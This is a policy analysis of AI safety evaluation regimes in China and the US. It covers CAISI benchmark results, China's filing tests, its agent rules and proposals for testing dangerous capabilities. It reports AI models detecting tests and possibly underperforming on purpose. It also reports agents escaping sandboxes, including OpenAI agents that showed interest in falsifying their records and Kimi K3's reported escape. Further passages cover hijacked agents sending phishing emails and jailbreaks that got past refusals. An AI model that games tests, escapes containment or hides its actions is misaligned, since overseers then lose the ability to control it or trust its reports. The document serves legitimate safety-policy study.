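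GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the US models. CAISI graded whether it complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A confident but useless answer would count against the model as much as working instructions, so the results don't show whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a weapon.

In these safeguard tests, the US models had their public filters on, while the Chinese models ran without added filters, as they would for someone who had downloaded them. The comparison is fair for a user choosing between them, but it doesn't isolate how well each developer trained its model to refuse, because part of the US models' advantage may come from the filters.

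The contrast was starker ten months earlier, when NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three models from OpenAI: GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss. The best US model solved over 20 percent more cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

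When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

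In July 2026, none of CAISI's publicly available hijacking attacks worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek has improved, because CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro has no results for malicious requests or hijacking. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, mostly ones that involved taking a program apart to see how it works. Repeating the request a few times got around the refusals.

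CAISI tested all these models with their trained-in refusals active, so its results give only a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the downloaded weights.

Testing is also getting harder. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never detecting that they were being tested to detecting it nearly as often as US models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could score well on refusals and still help an attacker later. It might also perform below its ability in a capability test, which gives testers another reason to treat a poor score with caution.

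### American tests of political content

CAISI also tests Chinese models for political content. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier models from China and to look for "malign foreign influence" from using rivals' systems. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to i-HLS.

On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Communist Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST reports that the three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the US models did.

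CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking an expanded version of the test in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, and its censorship was minimal in Spanish and Arabic. These figures can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had changed the questions.

In the same evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking scored high on censorship in Chinese but showed only moderate hacking ability.

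American and Chinese officials therefore both care what a chatbot says about Chinese politics, although they want different answers. An answer about Taiwan that CAISI counts as a Party narrative might be just what a Chinese tester wants. But CAISI, unlike the CAC, can't delay a launch.

The DeepSeek findings also served a political purpose. When Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced them, he claimed that "American AI dominates" and warned against relying on foreign AI. That is a reason to examine CAISI's choice of questions, but it doesn't explain why the same model answered differently in Chinese and English.

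TechRepublic notes that the censorship appears to be built into DeepSeek's models, since CAISI found it when running the weights locally, without DeepSeek's own service. So people who download a model may get some of the political limits its developer trained into it for the Chinese market, even though releasing weights doesn't by itself trigger a Chinese filing.

### Capability tests inside China

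Chinese researchers also test for dangerous capabilities, although no Chinese law requires it. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. She says the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government.

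The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the broadest study of this kind in July 2025. It runs to about 100 pages and covers around 20 Chinese and Western models, according to Import AI's *LLM bias; China cares about the same safety risks as us*, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, examined seven dangers:

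- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research outside human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory used two thresholds. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the "red line", its developer should suspend development or release. These thresholds resemble the risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice, but the laboratory has no power to enforce them.

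No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, crossed it for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and it called for more detailed study.

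Clark found the results similar to those of Western researchers. The cyber result is out of date because the tests took place a year before Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack. The biology finding is more troubling because later public tests of Chinese models don't settle it.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run safety tests since 2024. In July 2025 it released results for 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 models high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the mildest category. CAICT described the results again in a report that November.

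The report names few of the models it tested, so a company choosing a coding assistant couldn't use it to avoid the worst ones. CAICT's earlier quarterly tests didn't publicly link scores to companies either, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025). The high-risk label comes from CAICT's own scale for coding models and does not mean a model poses a catastrophic risk under EU or Californian definitions.

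Some of CAICT's other work focuses on content security. With Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, it examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers. About 6 percent of that reasoning touched on sensitive categories, and the testers called this a new kind of content security risk. In another test, a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 percent, or tripled, under attack. How alarming that is depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1 to 3 percent would be much less alarming than one from 20 to 60 percent.

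CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of assessments in June and July 2026. It planned to publicise the results and give certificates to the companies it assessed. Companies may value a certificate they can show to customers, but those that expect to do badly can choose not to register.

Independent testing in China also covers loss of control. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, monitors frontier models and reports the results in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In the first quarter of 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

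### What developers publish

Only nine of 857 Chinese AI releases (1.1 percent) had public safety results by the time they launched, according to October 2026 news reports on a study by the US research firm SemiAnalysis. The study covered releases from nine large companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 releases in total, including those published after launch.

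SemiAnalysis counted any specific safety result tied to a named model, including results on toxic language, privacy and refusals, but not general statements that a company had tested its model. At most nine of the models, therefore, had published tests of dangerous capabilities before launch.

The total of 857 also includes 116 research models, alongside 741 product models, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48. SemiAnalysis didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a company that thoroughly tested only its flagship and then released nine smaller versions would get credit for one release in ten. The firm warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety.

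The count also doesn't show that American developers do better on the same measure, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major models, but nobody would expect one for every small or experimental release.

SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. This narrower finding matters more for catastrophic risk. Counting small models separately can't explain the gap, because it concerns the companies' most capable products.

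Some Chinese developers may be testing their models without publishing the results. DeepSeek says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming and is developing internal systems for managing risk. SemiAnalysis left out general statements of this kind. DeepSeek's claim may be true, but outsiders can't tell which models it tested, what it tested them for or how they performed.

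Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* says it is unclear whether DeepSeek tested V3.2 for safety before releasing its weights. The article says the model was probably too weak to be dangerous, but argues that developers still need to test, because they can't take back the weights if they discover a danger later.

Governments also withhold results. A former US official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the findings stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive. During that time, an outsider would have found no US government evaluation of R1 and might have wrongly concluded that none existed.

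In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge that included a commitment to test. Zhipu had also signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to set thresholds for severe risks and publish a framework explaining how it would apply them. Neither pledge is legally binding.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations at China's main AI conference, says that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety more as legal compliance than as a research priority of their own. If so, companies will put most of their effort into the content tests they need for filing. CAISI found that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, two years after the Seoul pledge, the company published results for coding but none for cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

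## China's first rules that name dangerous capabilities

The Asia Society reported from China's main AI conference that Chinese laboratories treat safety mainly as legal compliance. If so, what they test for depends largely on what the law requires. Since 2024, Chinese officials have named weapons, malware and loss of control as dangers in texts addressed to AI developers, but none of the texts now in force appears to require companies to test their models for them. A mandatory standard for AI agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, might require such tests, but its drafters have until about the end of 2027 to finish it.

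| Text | Is it binding? | Whom it addresses | Does it require a test for dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's technical document, February 2024 | In practice, through the filing, until the 2025 standard succeeded it | Providers of public services | No |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Yes, but its AI article sets companies no detailed duties | Mainly the state | No |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Only as government policy | Officials and developers | None reported |
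| Industry ministry's benchmark, July 2026 | No | Companies that take part | No, judging by its announced subjects |
| Mandatory standard on agents, planned June 2026 | Yes, once issued | Probably companies that supply agents | Not yet known |
| Industry pact on agents, November 2026 | No | The 20 organisations behind it | No, only a general promise to assess risks |

### The clause of February 2024

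The technical document behind the Basic Requirements covered catastrophic risks more fully than the standard does. In CSET's translation, it told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks that generative AI may pose". Providers should be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. They should also focus on the risk of someone using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

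These capabilities are close to three of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice named more than a year later. The Chinese clause left out large-scale manipulation, as well as nuclear and radiological weapons.

The clause is in the version that TC260 issued on 29 February 2024, although some accounts call this text a draft. The confusion is understandable, because CSET had also translated an October 2023 draft, and TC260 published another draft in May 2024, when it began turning the document into a national standard.

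The clause on long-term risks had little practical force, however, because it is in chapter 4. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* tells providers to assess themselves against every provision in chapters 5 to 8 and to record whether the service conforms to each one. A provider could therefore report full conformity without asking whether its model could help someone grow a pathogen. The compulsory question bank didn't have to address this either, because it had to cover only the 31 listed risks.

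The clause appears to be missing from the 2025 standard, and none of that standard's 31 risks mentions malware, weapons or self-replication. TC260 doesn't seem to have explained why. It may have dropped the clause because officials use the standard to check compliance, and they can't easily check whether a company has paid close attention to something. It may also have chosen to cover the subject elsewhere. In September 2024 it published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance that now mentions both weapons and loss of control. Developers who helped write the standard may also have wanted the clause removed. There is no public evidence for any of these explanations.

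The clause had never required a test, so dropping it did not remove one. But the national standard no longer states, as the clause did, that every company preparing a filing is responsible for these dangers.

The amended Cybersecurity Law did not restore that message, because its article on AI names no particular danger. The CAC could equally cite it as a legal basis for testing models' knowledge of biological weapons or for testing political content more strictly.

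### The May 2026 policy on agents

TC260 had warned of loss of control in its framework since 2024. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. It also lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say.

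Reuters calls these measures "rules" in that report and "guidelines" in a version published by NDTV. Xinhua, the state news agency, also uses "guidelines" in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The document's Chinese title calls it "implementation opinions", a type of document the government uses to set a direction for officials and industry. It therefore ranks below the Interim Measures, which are a regulation. Neither version of the Reuters report mentions a compulsory test or a penalty.

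The Cyberspace Administration of China gave its reasons in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). It says agents have a lot of autonomy and extensive permissions on people's devices, so they can leak private information, do things nobody authorised or get out of control. Its examples are phone assistants, helpers built into devices and agents that run in the cloud. The Q&A does not mention a model copying itself to another computer to avoid being shut down.

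If a company asks an agent to delete old invoices and the agent also deletes the live customer database, that is an operational loss of control, and a fairly weak model could cause it. The phrase would also fit OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Good monitoring and a reliable way to stop the agent would help in both cases, so the policy could reduce some serious risks even if its drafters were thinking mostly about phones.

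But the measures Reuters describes deal with an agent that has already misbehaved. A developer could keep detailed logs and install a stop button without learning whether its model can falsify the logs or get around the button. It would have to test the model to find out.

The policy also has an economic purpose. The government wants more than 70 percent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. According to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, a later national plan raises the target to over 90 percent by 2030, from 40 percent in 2025, but doesn't explain how it calculates these figures. These targets give the government good reason to worry about agents that delete databases, whether or not it is concerned about human extinction.

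### The industry ministry's benchmark

In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for AI models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists its six subjects: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. Chen doesn't give a source for these risks, but they are very probably the ones in the Basic Requirements, which also have 31 risks in five groups.

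If so, the benchmark would make the test harder without changing what it looks for. The Basic Requirements rely on single questions from a question bank. The research centre plans to add stress tests and fuzzing, in which software feeds a system large numbers of unusual or malformed inputs to find out which ones make it fail. It also wants to reduce jailbreaks. A model that refused to insult an ethnic group when asked directly but insulted one in a role-play might pass the existing test and fail the new one.

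Better resistance to jailbreaks would also make it harder to get weapons instructions from a hosted chatbot, but none of the six subjects is the model's ability to produce them.

The benchmark is not binding. The centre says it wants to give industry a standard platform for compliance, but the CAC runs the filing process, and there is no sign that it will require a score on another ministry's test.

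### A mandatory standard for agents

The most important plan so far is for a national standard on the security of agent applications. It is the first of 29 mandatory standards listed in the Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), a notice of 27 June that orders work on them. The standard will be legally binding, unlike the Basic Requirements, which are formally only recommended. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

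The notice allows 18 months to write the standard, so it is due around the end of December 2027. The CAC, which the notice lists under its Party name, is responsible for the standard, and TC260 will manage the drafting. The notice names China Mobile, the standards institute CESI and the national computer emergency response centre as drafters. All three helped write the technical document of February 2024, so they know how to turn a broad concern into a question bank and a pass mark, but their experience is mostly with content and network security.

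No draft text seems to be public yet. The planned English title, "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application", suggests that the standard will cover products built on models. It might not apply to a laboratory that has a powerful model but has not yet built it into a product, just as the Interim Measures do not. The other 28 standards on the list cover products such as heated tobacco, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. China mainly uses mandatory standards to keep faulty products off the market, though this does not show what the agent standard will contain.

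TC260 could write very different tests under that title. One test might give an agent 1,000 ordinary office tasks, with access to files and a payment account, and count the tasks in which it does something nobody authorised. An agent that did so in 20 tasks would have a failure rate of 2 percent. Officials could set a pass mark for this as easily as they did for chatbot answers, but the result would only measure how reliable the product is in normal use.

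Testers could instead run a capability test, in which they put the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment, and tell it to break out any way it can. An agent that never overstepped in the office might still be able to escape.

Testers could also set the agent a task that it can't complete honestly and watch what it tries. OpenAI's agents were in roughly this position in July. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, the company set about 1,200 agents to work on a benchmark of software flaws, and they looked for ways out of their sandboxes to solve "impossible" tasks. At least a fifth showed interest in altering their own records to hide what they had done. This kind of test measures what an agent is inclined to do when it can't complete a task honestly, which neither the office tasks nor the order to escape would reveal.

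Related work is moving faster. By 30 July, Chinese standard setters had published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard*. This draft is separate from the mandatory standard.

### What officials said in September 2026

On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, described five AI security challenges at a press conference, including the risk of losing control of advanced models. She cited recent incidents at several large technology companies in which frontier models had got past sandboxes during safety tests and broken into real systems.

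Wang also said that as AI moves from answering questions to performing tasks, the risk shifts from harmful content to autonomous action, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. This comes close to an official argument for changing what is assessed, and it comes from the agency that runs China's content test. But she is not reported to have proposed a new test. According to Reuters, she asked for particular vigilance about models that escape their sandboxes.

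She was much less specific about biology than the 2024 clause was. She said AI had made it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, which might lead to more breaches of research ethics. In the published accounts, she did not mention weapons. Her list also included "technological hegemony", under which she complained about export controls and about misleading test reports that discredit other countries' models. She may well have been referring to CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and Moonshot.

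Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in the CAC's magazine less than two weeks later. He listed six risks, and the first was political: hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and threaten China's political system and ideology. The second was cyberattack, under which he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The other four were espionage and data leaks, foreign control of key technology, strain on existing laws and governance, and military use.

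The minister proposed more than Wang did. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight. Unlike the Interim Measures, a law covering research and development could apply to a model before its public launch. But the published accounts don't specify what reviewers would look for, and his six risks don't include a Chinese model escaping its developer's control.

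### Which way the rules are moving

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, takes Chen Yixin's article as proof that Beijing sees foreign models as a direct threat. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* summarises his comments to The New York Times. Gao expected China to treat its talks with the United States that month as a contest and to refuse to trade political security for an international safety agreement. On this view, Chinese officials mostly mean American AI when they talk about dangerous AI.

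Some Chinese coverage of the Hugging Face attack fits that view. ChinaTalk found writers presenting it as another case of American AI out of control and pointing out that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, for help. But a newspaper run by China's science ministry treated the attack as a problem for everyone, asking how people could detect such behaviour in time and stop groups of agents from making it worse. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, has since reportedly escaped from a British test environment, which makes it harder to call such behaviour an American problem.

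Gao's reading explains the minister's article well, but it doesn't explain the agent policy or the mandatory standard. A standard that binds suppliers of agents in China would do little against a foreign intelligence service using an American model. The minister's article is also a poor guide to what Chinese companies will have to test, because a state security minister's job is to look for foreign threats. The CAC is a better guide because it runs the filing and is responsible for the agent standard.

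Concern about faulty products explains them better. Beijing wants agents almost everywhere, and the May policy addresses what could go wrong when ordinary people and companies use them. Beijing may also be concerned about larger dangers. In July President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control", according to NDTV's version of the Reuters report. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework on 14 September, with an updated list of risks.

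Guidance of this kind has led to technical standards before. Sheehan and Singer point out that four months after publishing the first framework, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. But the standards from the first plan that had taken effect by October 2025 covered labelling AI-generated content, a subject the committee already knew how to regulate. It may not move as quickly on weapons.

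On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the state planning agency said that China was speeding up AI legislation and would write safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, from development to operation. Such standards could apply to a model that its developer has not released. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* adds that companies would have to be open about safety hazards, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods to ease the burden. Wang gave no list of capabilities to test for.

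A day later, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, issued a voluntary pact on AI agents. It calls for risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs in case an agent exceeds its permissions, leaks private data or gets out of control, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). Several of these organisations also helped write the 2024 technical document, so the pact may be an early sign of what industry would accept in the mandatory standard.

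China's rules have therefore begun to cover what AI does as well as what it writes. So far this extends only to how agents behave in use, and no binding rule yet covers how much damage a model could do if misused. The gap is clearest for biological weapons, because a person who wants help with a pathogen needs only a knowledgeable chatbot. Even a demanding standard for agents could leave that danger untested.

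## Could China's content tests be turned towards dangerous capabilities?

China already requires chatbots to go through a filing procedure before the public can use them, so the quickest way to require tests for dangerous capabilities may be to add them to that procedure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the CAC approve a filing only if the company has adopted a frontier safety policy and its model has passed such tests. A frontier safety policy commits a developer in advance to run certain tests, and to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a set level of danger.

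The paper appeared in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Four of its six authors work at Chinese universities. One of them, Geng Hong of Fudan University, may have helped write the existing test, since the Basic Requirements list a Hong Geng among their main drafters and Fudan among the drafting organisations.

The paper bases its argument on what Chinese leaders have already said. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. A frontier safety policy would serve the first two phases, since the company would write its plan before a danger arose and its tests would warn that the danger was approaching. The paper compares such a policy to fire-resistant building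 codes rather than fire escapes.

This is a shrewd way to address Chinese officials, but the emergency plan is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than the paper suggests. The plan's phrase for AI security uses the word *anquan*, which could cover almost anything. TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI, which the paper also cites, sort incidents into ten categories, and they list AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering alongside many problems that are more ordinary.

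### The two insertions

The filing has a documentary part and a testing part, and Zhang and colleagues would add something to each.

A company would submit a frontier safety policy along with its records on training data, annotation and monitoring. The policy would name, at a minimum, several capability thresholds that the current model has not reached and the extra safeguards that would apply at each. For example, a company whose model can answer textbook questions about viruses might promise not to release the weights of any later model that can help a beginner work out why an attempt to grow a virus failed.

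In the testing part, companies would run catastrophic-risk tests alongside the existing tests for 31 content risks. Zhang and colleagues suggest the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests as a possible starting point, and companies would report the results for every new frontier model.

The paper does not specify what would count as passing. Regulators could let companies set their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe safeguards at fixed thresholds. Under the first option, a company could pass by setting a threshold far above its model's capabilities. The second would give the CAC a firm reason to refuse a filing, but officials would have to decide how much biological knowledge to allow in a model.

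Zhang and colleagues have good reason to want a legal duty. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, but none had published the promised safety framework when the paper appeared. Five of the seventeen other signatories had not published one either. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues would like to see the duty in a future AI law, which would rank above a technical standard. They also cite TC260's 2024 clause on weapons and self-replication as a precedent, although that clause never required a test.

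They acknowledge limits to their proposal. Frontier safety policies deal mainly with foreseeable, measurable dangers, and they depend on good tests, sensible thresholds and companies that keep their word. The proposal combines government control, which can produce rigid requirements, with self-audits, in which companies may hide or underreport problems. It also does little for the response and recovery phases.

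### If the state can police 31 risks

Miles Kodama, who co-wrote the paper, argues more bluntly in his own name that a government able to enforce China's content rules can also make companies write safety policies and test how much their models help with biological weapons. The Chinese state already makes companies filter their training data and test their models at length, partly to keep the models from repeating coded political references such as "May 35", which stands for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen crackdown. Kodama considers these rules far more burdensome than Western rules on catastrophic risk.

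Kodama adds that this would be in the Communist Party's own interest. An AI catastrophe would hurt Chinese people and their rulers, and binding rules at home would make Beijing's appeals for international cooperation more believable.

The Chinese state could certainly order companies to run biology tests, but it might then receive hundreds of reports that nobody at the Cyberspace Administration of China could judge. Content rules are enforceable largely because an official can read a chatbot's answer and see that it is forbidden, whereas an official can't tell whether instructions for growing a pathogen would work just by reading them.

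The paper makes a similar leap when it treats the numerical pass marks in the Basic Requirements as evidence that regulators are willing to impose capability-based standards. The marks show that regulators favour numerical standards, but all of them measure training data or what a model says in its ordinary state, rather than what it can do.

It is also unclear whether officials want such tests. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

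### What would carry over

The most valuable part of China's existing system is the regulator's power to block a launch. A company that wants Chinese customers has to satisfy the regulator first, so it would have a strong commercial reason to take a new test for dangerous capabilities seriously. The American state laws give officials no comparable power over a release.

China also has people who know how to run a testing regime, among them the drafters of the Basic Requirements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a growing number of Chinese organisations that evaluate AI safety, though it says the science of measurement is immature in China and everywhere else. A capability test would need companies' self-assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, and in September 2026 Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told the state broadcaster CCTV that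 China was combining all three.

In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under the CAC, said that China still lacked regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Guardrails are much closer to the CAC's existing work than pathogens are. If regular testing of guardrails is still an ambition, the CAC probably couldn't take on capability tests quickly.

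Three duties on providers would carry over with some changes:

- **Reporting.** Providers must already tell the authorities about illegal output. They would need new triggers, because a model that copies itself to another server during development may not have produced a single forbidden sentence.
- **Re-testing.** Providers must repeat their assessment after important updates. For capabilities, "important" should cover a large increase in training or access to new tools. An update that made a model much better at hacking might not change its answers about history at all.
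- **Input monitoring.** The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to screen what users type, with keywords and classifiers, and to suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material. Models that run on phones must keep safety logs.

Monitoring would be particularly useful against misuse. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI has used it to stop scams, influence operations and malware campaigns. A provider could add a classifier for suspicious questions about pathogens to the system it now uses to detect political ones. A careful attacker could still spread harmless-looking questions over several accounts, and nobody monitors a model running on the attacker's own computer.

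### What would have to be built

Zhang and colleagues name three kinds of capability test that leading Western developers already use: questions about dangerous knowledge, multi-step tasks, and studies of how much a model helps real people. Only the questions resemble any part of China's content test, and they would still need to be handled differently.

To find out what dangerous information a model can provide, testers need a version that doesn't refuse requests. The Interim Measures exempt development that doesn't involve offering a service to the public, so a company could probably make such a version without breaking them. The company would have to guard that version carefully, because it would readily produce content that the rules forbid.

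Companies would also have to drop a practice that the Basic Requirements encourage. The standard suggests that a company can make a model safer by building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model and then testing again. This makes sense for content, where the aim is better answers. But a model that has learned to decline the questions in a capability test may still know as much as it did before.

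A hacking test needs a simulated network, software tools and hours of computing time for each attempt. The tester records how far the model got, which takes more skill than marking an answer acceptable or unacceptable. The test environment also has to contain the model, and Kimi K3's reported escape suggests that this is difficult even for experienced testers.

Studies with people take even longer. Suppose testers give 20 beginners a search engine and another 20 the same search engine plus the model, and ask both groups to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. Four people succeed in the first group and nine in the second. The success rate is 45 percent with the model and 20 percent without it, but with groups this small the difference could plausibly be chance. A larger study would give a clearer answer but might delay the filing by months.

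Testing for dangerous capabilities also requires specialist knowledge. A trained annotator can recognise an insult to an ethnic group, but only a specialist can tell that one wrong temperature makes a set of instructions useless. Some of the best test questions are themselves hazardous because they reveal which steps are difficult. If hundreds of companies wrote their own questions about making pathogens, as they now do for content, they would spread the knowledge that the tests are meant to restrict.

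The filing system would also need to cover more models. If the proposal relies on the filing alone, it will miss a dangerous model that a company only uses internally or posts for download.

### Adding a 32nd risk

Adding weapons to the list of 31 risks without changing the scoring would be the easiest reform, but it would be almost useless.

Suppose a test bank had the minimum 2,000 questions and 50 of them were about weapons, as many as the standard requires for subversion. A model that answered all 50 with usable instructions, but answered everything else well, would score 97.5 percent. It needs only 90 percent to pass.

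The tester may draw only 1,000 questions at random, and roughly 25 of them will be about weapons. The model can fail all of those, give 75 bad answers on other subjects and still pass. Even if the sample included all 50 weapons questions, failing every one would lower the model's score by only 5 percentage points.

The separate refusal test is stricter, but it has the same flaw. If 20 of the 500 questions that a model must refuse were about weapons, a model that answered all 20 and refused the other 480 would have a refusal rate of 96 percent, just above the required 95. In a random sample of 300 questions, it would answer 12 on average, and the limit is 15. It would exceed that limit in only about one sample in twenty.

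Both results come from pooling. Averaging makes failures interchangeable, which is tolerable when the worst outcome of each is an offensive sentence. But avoiding regional discrimination doesn't make up for providing a working recipe for nerve gas.

Regulators could fix the pooling by requiring a 95 percent refusal rate on weapons questions alone. But a 5 percent failure rate is still high when users can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With fifty attempts, it is about 92 percent. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but an attacker also learns from each refusal and can change the wording.

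### Why perfect refusal would not be enough

Even if the pass mark were raised to 100 percent, a regulator could see identical scores from two models with very different capabilities. One has never learned any advanced chemistry and declines the questions because they sound violent. The other could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, but its developer has trained it thoroughly to refuse.

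Removing a model's refusals, through a jailbreak or fine-tuning, makes it dangerous only if it has the knowledge a poisoner needs. Several of China's best developers routinely publish their weights, so Chinese regulators have more reason than most to know whether the models they approve have that knowledge.

Refusal tests measure a safeguard, and a good safeguard reduces the risk from a hosted chatbot. But a regulator can't tell how strong a model's safeguards need to be without first finding out what the model can do.

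### A design that could work

A working system would keep the content test as it is and put a separate capability assessment in front of it. Each danger would have its own threshold, and a good result on one could not offset a bad result on another. The assessment would apply to the model, before anyone builds a service on it, publishes its weights or uses it widely inside the company. It might look like this:

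| Danger | Quick screening | Full test if the screening raises concern | If the model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Secret questions, marked by specialists | Study with beginners and harmless stand-in tasks | No release of weights; public access only behind safeguards that withstand expert attack |
| Cyberattack | Short hacking tasks | Many attempts on defended simulated networks | Full abilities for vetted users only |
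| Loss of control | Attempts to copy itself or switch off monitoring in a sandbox | Long tasks that it can't complete honestly | No unsupervised use, including inside the company |

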